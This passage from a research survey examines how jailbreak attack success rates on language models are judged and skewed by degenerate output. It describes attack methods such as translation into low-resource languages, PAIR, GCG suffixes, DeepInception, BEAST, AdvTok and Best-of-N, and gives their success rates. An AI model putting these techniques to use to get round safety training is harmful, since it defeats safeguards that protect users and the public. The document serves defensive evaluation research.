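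A detailed, convincing answer with s = c = 5 scores 1. Nonsense can score 0 in two ways. Souly and colleagues instruct the judge to treat a response as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant to the request, or no specific information that would help the user. All three replies fit this description, so r = 1 and the score is 0. If the judge doesn't apply this instruction but gives the lowest ratings, s = c = 1, the score is still 0.

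Souly and colleagues made a refusal cancel the other ratings because they noticed that a model could score highly on both by answering an irrelevant question. They state that incoherent responses should receive 0, but the formula alone doesn't ensure this, because the judge must first recognise the response as useless. The judge is also instructed to "err on the side of giving higher scores" when in doubt.

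The effect of a lenient rating depends on the cut-off for success. Suppose the judge doesn't mark the garbled reply as a refusal and gives it s = 3, because the reply names a latch and a lid, and c = 2. The score is 3/8, or 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, so they would record a failure. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.25, so the same reply would be a success. Two tests that use the StrongREJECT judge can therefore label the same reply differently even if the judge gives it the same ratings in both.

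### JADES's sub-questions

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their judging methods lacked criteria specific to each request. JADES generates such criteria automatically. A language model splits the request into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The system then divides the response into sentences, discards the irrelevant ones and matches the rest to the sub-questions. A judge scores each answer on five levels, from 0 ("not answered at all") to 1. With weights wᵢ and scores aᵢ, the total is

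Z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n

A total of 0.25 or less is a failure. A blank reply contains no sentences, so every sub-question should score 0. The looping reply may pass the relevance check because it mentions the box, but it should also score 0 because it doesn't answer any of the sub-questions.

The garbled reply is a harder test. Suppose the sub-questions are which part to press (weight 0.5), how to lift the lid (0.3) and whether a tool is necessary (0.2). The judge might score the first at 0.5 because the reply contains the word "latch". With no credit on the others, the total is 0.25, which is still a failure. To pass, the reply would need a higher score on the first sub-question or credit on another. Using several questions therefore limits the effect of one lenient score, unless that question carries most of the weight.

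### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests, giving 150 combinations of request and model for each attack.

The first judge was a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, taking helpfulness and harmlessness into account. The third was Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, which applied StrongREJECT's rubric. The percentages below combine results from the three models.

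| Attack | Method | Word matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sends the request in Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Uses another model to refine the prompt over several rounds | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | Has the target model rephrase the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | Adds an adversarial suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
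| DeepInception | Wraps the request in layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a prompt by genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | Uses persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | Adds twenty examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | Sends the request unchanged | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first under word matching and the classifier but last under the rubric. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under word matching and in 4 under the rubric. One reason is that, as described earlier, 31 of 50 Vicuna responses merely translated the request back into English.

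The classifier had labelled 40 of those 50 responses as successes. Since 31 of the 50 only restated the request and 19 did not, at least 21 of the 40 must have been restatements. These restatements were readable, so the gap of 93 percentage points shows how badly a judge can mislabel failed answers and doesn't measure how many responses were blank, looping or garbled.

Word matching also missed some successes, because a response can contain a phrase from the list and still help the attacker. On Vicuna, it gave a success rate of 40% for the in-context attack, compared with 44% under the rubric, and 92% for persuasive prompts, compared with 100%. The classifier accepted far more translation responses than the rubric did but none of the DeepInception ones, so it was not consistently stricter. Without human labels for each response, Nguyen and colleagues could not tell which judge was right in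 most of these cases.

The rubric's results also need some caution. Its judge, Qwen3-30B, helped create the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was not independent of those attacks. Nobody has checked its accuracy as a StrongREJECT judge on these responses either. The exact cut-off for success probably mattered little, because average scores were within about 0.05 of the success rates for every attack and model. This suggests that most responses scored close to 0 or 1.

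The number of attempts changed the rankings even with the same judge. On Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% under the rubric with one response per request, and rewriting scored 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five responses and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. These figures do not separate real successes from the judge's mistakes.

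The same uncertainty affects the test, described earlier, in which Llama 2-7B answered each unaltered request 100 times. With a single attempt, all three judges had given this model a success rate of 0% without an attack. With 100 samples at a temperature of 0.8, a common default, the rates were:

| How the responses were judged | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Word matching | 100% |
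| Classifier | 80% |
| Rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual review | About 42% |

The manual review relied on one author's subjective judgment, but it mostly agreed with the rubric on the cases that the rubric had accepted.

A very small error rate could account for the gap between the rubric and the manual review. Out of 50 requests, the rubric accepted 25 and the review about 21. Suppose the review was exactly right and the four extra successes were mistakes among the other 29 requests. If the judge wrongly accepts each failed response with probability f, independently, then

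1 − (1 − f)^100 = 4/29

This gives f of about 0.15%, or three errors in every 2,000 responses. Nguyen and colleagues do not determine how many of the successes gained by repeated sampling are harmful answers that the model usually withholds, and how many are incoherent text that the judge counts as successful.

### How the judges compare with human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports that researchers rarely check the judges they use to measure success rates. Souly and colleagues did so when they introduced StrongREJECT. They collected responses from four models under 17 jailbreak methods, and five people rated how far each response was jailbroken. They used the median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the reference score for each of 1,361 responses.

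| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average size of error | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The last column compares how judges and humans ranked the jailbreak methods used on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Word matching tended to reverse the human ranking, so its errors did not cancel out when the researchers compared attacks. Souly and colleagues attribute much of earlier judges' overstatement to jailbreaks that make a model willing to answer but less able to answer well.

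Responses that people rated as completely harmless received an average score of 0.039 from the StrongREJECT rubric. This is only indirect evidence that nonsense scores near zero, because the harmless responses also included refusals, which are easier to recognise.

Mu compared six judges on two existing sets of human-labelled responses. The judges were HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, JADES and JailMeter, which extracts the relevant evidence from a response before judging it. All except HarmBench's classifier used the same language model, an uncensored version of Qwen chosen because it was less likely to refuse to read harmful text. Differences between those five judges therefore come mainly from their methods.

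JailbreakQR, the larger set, contains 400 responses from four models under five attacks, including refusals. JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of them, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JADES accepted 5.8% of the responses that people had labelled as failures (its false-positive rate). Chu and colleagues, who created both JADES and JailbreakQR, had reported 98.5% agreement for JADES, so some of its accuracy evidently depends on the model that runs it.

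JailMeter-Eva contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, with refusals left out. People labelled 73 as successes and 257 as failures. These totals, together with the accuracy and F1 scores that Mu reports, determine how many failures each of three judges wrongly accepted. (F1 combines the share of accepted responses that are real successes with the share of real successes that the judge accepts.)

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Failures wrongly accepted | False-positive rate |
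|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 89.3% | 10 of 257 | 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 85.0% | 15 of 257 | 5.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 69.6% | 30 of 257 | 11.7% |

HarmBench came third on this set too, and JailbreakRadar did substantially worse than the leading three on both. JADES and StrongREJECT, which divide the decision into parts, did better than the two judges that rely mainly on a single prompted verdict. One set comes from JADES and the other from JailMeter, which could favour those two judges, but JADES also led on JailMeter's set.

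Mu does not report results for degenerate responses separately, and neither set has a label for them. The comparison therefore cannot show whether any of these judges handles such text correctly. JADES wrongly accepted 10 of the 257 failures in JailMeter-Eva. If the set contained five garbled responses, JADES could have accepted all five or none with the same overall error rate.

A judge's overall false-positive rate also depends on the mix of failures in the test. Suppose a judge marks 2% of refusals and 60% of garbled responses as successful attacks. Its false-positive rate is about 2.6% if 1% of an attack's failures are garbled and the rest are refusals, but 31% if half are garbled. *LLM Judges Fail to Reliably Measure Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns more generally that an apparently stronger attack may only exploit a judge's false positives, while an apparently robust model may write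 in a style that makes the judge miss real successes. An error rate measured on mostly coherent responses is therefore a poor estimate of the judge's error rate on an attack or defence that often produces nonsense.

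## How far degenerate output moves the reported rates

The effect of degenerate output on a success rate depends on how much of it there is, how often the judge mistakes it for a success, and what the model would otherwise have written. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, most results hardly changed, but in a few, whether a defence appeared to help or do harm depended on how such output was counted.

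### The measured rate as a sum over outcomes

Every response in a test is either a harmful answer, degenerate output or something else, usually a refusal. Let h, d and o be the shares of these outcomes, which add up to 1. Let q_h, q_d and q_o be the chances that the judge flags each kind of response, meaning that it labels the response a successful attack. The expected success rate is then

ASR = h·q_h + d·q_d + o·q_o

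Suppose that 10 of 100 responses are harmful answers, 20 are degenerate and 70 are refusals. If the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers, 73% of the degenerate responses and 2% of the refusals, the expected rate is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.25

The test reports 25%, although only 10% of the responses are harmful. Degenerate output contributes 14.6 of the 25 points.

Degenerate output also replaces coherent responses, so its net effect depends on which ones it replaces. If a share x of the responses changes from refusals to degenerate output, the rate changes by x(q_d − q_o). If the same share changes from harmful answers instead, the rate changes by x(q_d − q_h). The table gives the change in percentage points when 20 of 100 responses become degenerate, for the judge above and for a stricter one that never flags degenerate text.

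| What the degenerate responses replaced | Judge flags 73% of them | Judge flags none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 harmful answers | −3.4 | −18.0 |

When a model starts producing nonsense, the first judge makes it look much less safe if it used to refuse, and the second makes it look much safer if it used to comply.

### A defence against unusual tokenization

Wolf and colleagues studied attacks that change how a request is split into tokens without changing its text. For example, a model might normally receive "latch" as one token, but the word can also be split into "lat" and "ch". Training text almost always uses the standard split. Models usually interpret other splits correctly too, but they refuse less often.

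The researchers tested this on OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Harmful requests in the standard division drew no unsafe responses, while random divisions drew them in 22.8% of attempts. AdvTok, an automated search for divisions that make the model comply, succeeded on 40% of requests. A probe of the model's internal state detected all harmful requests in the standard division but only 31.7% after AdvTok. This suggests the attack suppresses the internal signal that leads to a refusal.

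Their defence, consistency training, teaches a model to treat a request the same way however it is divided. A frozen copy of the model receives the request in its standard form, while a trainable copy receives the standard form and eight random divisions. Training then reduces the differences between the two copies, using the standard form and the two random divisions that differ most. The training data contained 320 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and about 3,800 ordinary instructions. None were labelled to show what the model should refuse.

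The researchers compared several versions of this training. In output matching, the two copies must assign the same next-token probabilities throughout an answer written by the frozen copy. In end-of-prompt matching, they must have the same internal state in every layer at the last token before the answer. Prompt-and-answer matching also requires this at the tokens of the answer.

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b in these ways and attacked each trained model separately, using 200 AdvBench requests held out from training. Besides AdvTok, they used BEAST, which adds an adversarial suffix, and Charmer, which changes individual characters in the request. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses. The table gives attack success rates under greedy decoding, with degenerate responses counted as failed attacks.

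| Model | Attack | Untrained | Output matching | End-of-prompt matching | Prompt-and-answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | AdvTok | 32.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BEAST | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Charmer | 48.0% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 18.0% |
| gemma-3-4b | AdvTok | 38.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| gemma-3-4b | BEAST | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 76.0% |
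| gemma-3-4b | Charmer | 8.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | AdvTok | 40.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | BEAST | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% | 74.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Charmer | 50.0% | 41.6% | 46.7% | 36.5% |

All three versions protected well against AdvTok, the attack they were designed for. Against BEAST, output matching and prompt-and-answer matching made gemma and OLMo more vulnerable. Wolf and colleagues emphasise that end-of-prompt matching was the only version that lowered the success of both attacks on all three models, but for gemma this result depends on how they counted degenerate output.

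### How often the judge flagged degenerate text

Wolf and colleagues automatically identified degenerate responses by their length, word variety and compressibility. Llama Guard classified 73% of them as unsafe, compared with 16% of the other responses.

The 73% is a false-positive rate, provided that these responses contain nothing harmful, as the researchers state. The 16% is not a false-positive rate, because the other responses include real harmful answers that the judge was right to flag. In the notation above, it is a weighted average of q_h and q_o:

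(h·q_h + o·q_o) / (h + o) = 0.16

Comparing 73% with 16% probably understates how much more often the judge was wrong about degenerate text, because some of the readable responses it flagged may have been harmful. If 10% of the readable responses were harmful and the judge flagged all of them, it wrongly flagged about 6.7% of the rest. If 16% were harmful and the judge flagged exactly those, it made no mistakes on readable text.

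### A defence whose effect changes sign

The largest change occurred when BEAST attacked gemma-3-4b with greedy decoding. The untrained model gave unsafe responses to 93 of the 200 requests, or 46.5%. After end-of-prompt matching, Llama Guard flagged 128 responses, or 64.0%, so the defence seemed to have made the model easier to attack. But about 82 of the trained model's responses were degenerate. When these were not counted as successes, 49 successes remained, or 24.5%, so the defence seemed to have cut the success rate almost in half.

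The untrained model's 46.5% also excludes any degenerate responses that the judge flagged. Fewer than 5% of its responses were degenerate, so at most nine were excluded this way, and its rate as judged could not have exceeded 51%. The reversal therefore holds, and it also appears at a sampling temperature of 1, where the untrained model scored 40.0% and the trained model scored 53.3% as judged and 33.5% after the correction.

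The two greedy counts for the trained model differ by 79 responses, so the judge flagged about 96% of the degenerate output in this test, well above the 73% it flagged overall. A tester who knew only the overall figure might have corrected the rate by subtracting 0.41 × 0.73 from 0.64, which gives 34%, almost ten points too high. The chance q_d varies with the kind of degenerate text a model produces, so it is not fixed for a given judge.

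The trained gemma model was also badly damaged. On harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, 29% of its greedy answers were degenerate. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.5% to about 20%, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 73% to 29%. Yet its refusal rate on those harmless prompts fell from 7% to 3%, which would look like an improvement on its own. Much of the apparent protection against BEAST therefore probably came from a general loss of ability.

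The mathematics score alone would not have been enough to identify the cause. Wolf and colleagues also trained gemma with StochasTok, an older method that varies the tokenization of both requests and answers. The resulting model lost as much on GSM8K but gave no degenerate answers to the harmless prompts.

End-of-prompt matching affected Llama-3.2-3B more selectively. The model often gave degenerate answers to harmful requests, even without an attack, but none of its greedy answers to the harmless prompts were degenerate. Its GSM8K accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, although its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 29 points.

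One plausible cause of the breakdowns is that end-of-prompt matching constrains the model's state just before the answer but not the answer itself. Prompt-and-answer matching also constrains the answer, and the gemma version trained that way produced degenerate text in only 7% of greedy responses under BEAST and in none of its answers to harmless prompts. Wolf and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they trained each gemma version only once.

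### How many results changed

The main comparison covers 55 combinations of model, training method and attack, including untrained models and tests without an attack. In 47 of them, including all the OLMo results, fewer than 5% of responses were degenerate whether decoding was greedy or sampled, so excluding these responses could not have changed the rate by as much as five points. Six of the eight exceptions involve end-of-prompt matching, and the table gives their results with greedy decoding.

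| Model and attack | Untrained | Trained, as judged | Trained, degenerate counted as failures | Degenerate share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no attack | 1.0% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AdvTok | 32.0% | 17.0% | 1.5% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Charmer | 48.0% | 57.5% | 36.5% | 24% |
| gemma-3-4b, AdvTok | 38.5% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 6% |
| gemma-3-4b, BEAST | 46.5% | 64.0% | 24.5% | 41% |
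| gemma-3-4b, Charmer | 8.5% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 9% |

The apparent effect of the training also changes sign for Llama under Charmer. With no attack, a rise from 1% to 19% shrinks to a difference of one response after correction. In the other three rows, the effect changes in size but not direction. The remaining two exceptions are the other two versions of gemma under BEAST, and both were more vulnerable than the untrained model by either count.

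Where degenerate output is rare, other mistakes by the judge can matter more. Wolf and colleagues hand-labelled 56 responses that Llama Guard had judged unsafe. They found 39 harmful answers, 9 responses that did not address the request, 7 refusals and 1 degenerate response. One person labelled this small sample, which came from an earlier round of tests with a formatting error, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

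### Which responses belong in the total

Even if the judge never counts degenerate output as a success, the tester must decide whether to include it in the total. Suppose that 20 of 100 responses are harmful answers, 40 are degenerate and 40 are refusals, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often one attempt yields harmful help | 20 / 100 | 20% |
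| How often the model complies when its response is readable | 20 / 60 | 33% |
| The most it could have complied if nothing had broken down | (20 + 40) / 100 | 60% |

The first rate is the right one for an attacker who gets one attempt and cannot change the settings. The last is a worst case, which counts every degenerate response as a success that a different sample or decoding rule might have produced. In general, the rate without any breakdowns would lie between h and h + d, so if 40% of responses are degenerate, the range is 40 percentage points wide.

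The 33% is a reasonable estimate within that range only if the degenerate responses would have divided between compliance and refusal in the same proportion as the readable ones. This is doubtful for circuit breakers, which disrupt the model because it has begun to comply, so the rate without breakdowns could be much closer to 60%. If an attack mostly garbles responses that would have been refusals, the rate could be close to 20%. The rate over readable responses is also unstable when few are readable. An attack that breaks 95 of 100 responses and obtains 3 harmful answers from the other 5 would score 60%.

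For gemma under BEAST, the defence's apparent benefit nearly disappears when only readable responses are counted. About 118 of the trained model's greedy responses were readable, and the judge flagged 49 of them, or 41.5%. The untrained model's rate was between 46.5% and 49%. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance. At temperature 1, the rate was about 42% for the trained model and between 40% and 42% for the untrained one.

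When the trained gemma wrote readable text, BEAST succeeded about as often as it had before the training. If every degenerate response had instead been a success, the trained model's success rate under greedy decoding would have been about 65%, well above the untrained model's. The data show that the training reduced the amount of harmful text under these settings, but not that it made gemma better at resisting BEAST. The results for Llama and OLMo do not have this problem, because few of their responses under BEAST were degenerate.

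### Rare errors under repeated sampling

In the earlier example of repeated sampling, 2% of the responses were degenerate and the judge accepted all of them. If it flags only 73% of them and makes no other mistakes, each response has a 0.02 × 0.73 = 1.46% chance of being a false success. If the responses are independent and none is harmful, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is

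1 − (1 − d·q_d)^K = 1 − 0.9854^K

The false success rate is about 14% for 10 attempts per request, 52% for 50 and 77% for 100. A tester who samples 100 responses per request would report that the attack works on 77% of requests, although the model helped with none of them. The share of degenerate responses would have to be below about 0.07%, or 7 in 10,000, to keep the false success rate below 5% with the same judge and 100 attempts.

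The 77% figure assumes that errors are independent, as Nguyen and colleagues note of a similar calculation. Degenerate output may cluster on certain requests, which would lower the false success rate. If a tenth of the requests produced all of it, and 20% of the responses to each were degenerate, the overall share would still be 2%. Nearly all of those requests would produce a false success within 100 attempts and the rest would produce none, so the false success rate would be about 10%.

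Higher temperatures can instead give more requests a small chance of success. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses from two Llama 2 models under many decoding settings. The average success rate per response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose steadily with temperature, because many requests that had almost never succeeded now occasionally did.

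Real compliance could cause this pattern, and so could occasional nonsense that the judge accepts. In another of their tests, Llama 2-7B answered each unaltered request 50 times at temperature 2, and 83% of the requests had at least one response judged successful. High temperatures make garbled text more likely, but the researchers do not report what share of the responses was degenerate, so it is unknown how much garbled text contributed to the 83%. Its contribution is also unknown in the test by Nguyen and colleagues with 100 samples per request.

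*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the audit cited earlier on attacks that exploit a judge's false positives, shows that repeated attempts can change which attack appears strongest. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had labeled harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that looks most harmful. In one comparison on a small Gemma model, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of responses labeled harmful by the judge that people also considered harmful.

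This correction covers every kind of false positive, and the audit does not separate degenerate text from the other kinds. The researchers recommend collecting several accepted responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of accepted responses are harmful, a single one has a 30% chance of being a real success, while five independent ones have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of including at least one. But five accepted responses stuck in the same loop are hardly better evidence than one, because they all depend on the same mistake by the judge.

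### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two conditions together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the two rates to estimate quantities that make sense to compare. A rate for one attempt and a rate for the best of 100 fail this test. A rate over all responses and a rate over only readable ones also fail it if the degenerate shares are large.

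The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected rate as

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. This is the earlier sum with degenerate output and refusals combined into a single group of failures. The false-positive rate is therefore an average over that group:

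FPR = (d·q_d + o·q_o) / (d + o)

Because this average depends on the mix of failures, using the same judge for both systems is not enough to make their rates comparable.

Even when a judge is equally accurate on two systems, it can distort their success rates by different amounts. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each one's responses correctly. The expected measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly accepts 30% of the first system's failures and 16% of the second's. They also cite a finding that two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

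Comparing every system with a common reference could cancel out the errors they share. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses this approach because its judge wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of hazardous ones. If those error rates applied to every system, a true hazardous-response rate of 10% would appear as about 42%, and a true rate of 20% as about 47%. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating the absolute rates as precise, but describes the judge as stable enough for relative grades.

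Comparing a system with a reference removes only the errors that the two share. Suppose one system produces degenerate text in a tenth of its responses, in place of other safe ones, while the reference produces none. If the judge flagged 73% of that text, as Llama Guard did, and 37.9% of the safe responses it replaced, the system's measured rate would rise by 0.1 × (0.73 − 0.379), or about 3.5 points. A true increase of nearly 8 points in hazardous responses would have the same effect in this benchmark.

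## Fluent but weaker answers, and what happens in more capable models

An attack can damage a model's answer without making it degenerate. The answer may be fluent but wrong, or too vague to help the attacker.

Fluent mistakes and degenerate output both lower a model's accuracy, and an accuracy score alone cannot separate them. If a model never refuses, a share d of its responses is degenerate, and it gets a fraction a of the rest right, then

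accuracy = (1 − d) × a

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% under attack, the model may have broken down in a third of its responses and answered the rest as accurately as before, or it may have written readable text throughout but made more mistakes. Breakdowns and accuracy loss did not always occur together in the tests by Wolf and colleagues. One model often broke down on harmful requests but stayed good at mathematics, while another lost most of its mathematical accuracy without giving degenerate answers to harmless prompts.

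### Willing but less able

An early study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and it printed the opening of a response that looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack in 2024, read the full responses, and found most of them vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that many jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well.

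This is hard to test on a safety-trained model, because a bad answer may reflect either reluctance or inability. Souly and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which reluctance should play no part. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 forbidden requests, sent them to Dolphin, a version of Mixtral trained to answer anything, and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT rubric. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from three safety-trained models tended to produce the lowest scores.

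Some of this trend may come from degenerate output. The researchers measured willingness by checking for a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense counted as willingness. An attack that garbles a model's text would therefore seem to make safety-trained models more willing while lowering Dolphin's score. Souly and colleagues describe the damage as lower coherence, relevance, accuracy and detail, but don't say how much each contributed. The MMLU test also had only 171 questions, which at 80% accuracy gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

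The typical jailbreak was weak, but the models were still not safe. If an attacker could pick the best of the jailbreaks for each request, the average score on the three safety-trained models was between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, call useless jailbreak answers hallucinations. They distinguish answers that contradict the request, answers that stray from the context, answers with false facts, and text that is incoherent or repetitive. Only the last group overlaps with degenerate output. Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, starts from HarmBench's classifier and adds checks, such as whether the text is coherent, whether its claims match an expert's reference answer and whether any code in it runs.

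The BabyBLUE paper tested 28 models under 16 attack methods, and its extra checks lowered success rates considerably. On a supplementary set of requests, a version of GCG succeeded against Llama 2-7B 51% of the time according to word matching, 28% according to HarmBench and 9% according to BabyBLUE. Human experts reviewed 200 responses and found 90 harmful.

| Judge | Harmful responses accepted, of 90 | Other responses wrongly accepted, of 110 |
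|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 40 | 55 |
| HarmBench classifier | 70 | 40 |
| BabyBLUE | 68 | 11 |

More than a third of the responses that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful were not harmful by the experts' standard. In Souly and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, the same classifier had almost no average bias. One likely reason is that Mei and colleagues expect a harmful answer to be factually correct or to work, and a fluent answer can easily fail that test. They don't report how many of the 40 errors were incoherent text, so the drop from 28% to 9% is not an estimate of the share of degenerate responses.

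### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether harmful instructions would work takes expertise, and few testers have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, either by instruction or by fine-tuning, and then used jailbreaks to get the models to answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusals. To check whether the rewording itself lowered accuracy, they made another version of the problems about unicorns and potions.

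The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (A₀ − A_j) / A₀

A₀ is the accuracy of the unrestricted model, and A_j is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. Under the PAIR attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B had a tax of 91% on school mathematics, which means its accuracy fell from 93.9% to about 8%.

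The tax varied greatly between attacks that succeeded about equally often. An instruction that cancelled the order to refuse caused no loss, and fine-tuning caused little, so getting past a model's refusals need not make its answers worse. The tax on Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 26%, although PAIR and a related attack got answers from it more than 99% of the time. The published examples show fluent mistakes. In one, the model reasoned step by step through a pay calculation, assigned some of the raises to the wrong shipments, and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

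This measure can leave out degenerate output entirely. Nikolić and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the response gives an answer in a prescribed format, and a response stuck in a loop may never give one. Suppose the unrestricted model gets 90 of 100 questions right. Under attack, it loops on 40 and answers the other 60, getting 54 right. Its accuracy on the answered questions is still 90%, so the tax is zero, although the attacker gets 40% fewer correct answers. The loops would show up only as a lower success rate, which doesn't distinguish them from refusals.

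The type of question also limits how large the tax can be. A model that guesses among four options still gets 25% right, so on the biology questions, where Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 79.2%, pure guessing would give a tax of 68%. In open-ended mathematics, guesses are almost never right, so the tax can approach 100%.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax is lower for larger models. Under most attacks, it was similar for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 Anthropic study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, came to a different conclusion about newer models. The study tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. The researchers asked each question in ten ways, such as with or without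 step-by-step reasoning, and kept the best result for each jailbreak and for the baseline without a jailbreak.

The average relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. Based on the published accuracies, the loss was about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 without extended thinking.

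| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal and jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal and jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
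| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

CloningScenarios accounts for most of the loss in Opus 4.6. Without it, the average loss falls from 7.7% to about 3.5%. All the baseline scores on that set are multiples of 1/33, which suggests it has only 33 questions, so a single question may be worth 3 points.

Adversarial suffixes barely weakened the answers of any of the models. The suffixes came from an existing GCG collection, and the models could apparently answer as if they weren't there. Most studies of small open models instead use GCG to optimise suffixes on the target model itself, and this result is weak evidence about the effect of those suffixes.

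The larger losses came mainly from jailbreaks that disguise the text, so that the model must decode it before answering. In a sample of GPQA responses from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Stronger models decode better, which probably explains much of the improvement.

Losses also tended to be larger on questions that need more reasoning. Letting the models reason raised their normal scores by 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it rests on five question sets that also differ in subject, length and format. In a preliminary test with longer research tasks, where the model used tools and delegated work, nine jailbreaks lowered the average score of a variant of Opus 4.6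 by 40%. Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from under 2% to 76%, and the agents often did not follow the format the jailbreak required.

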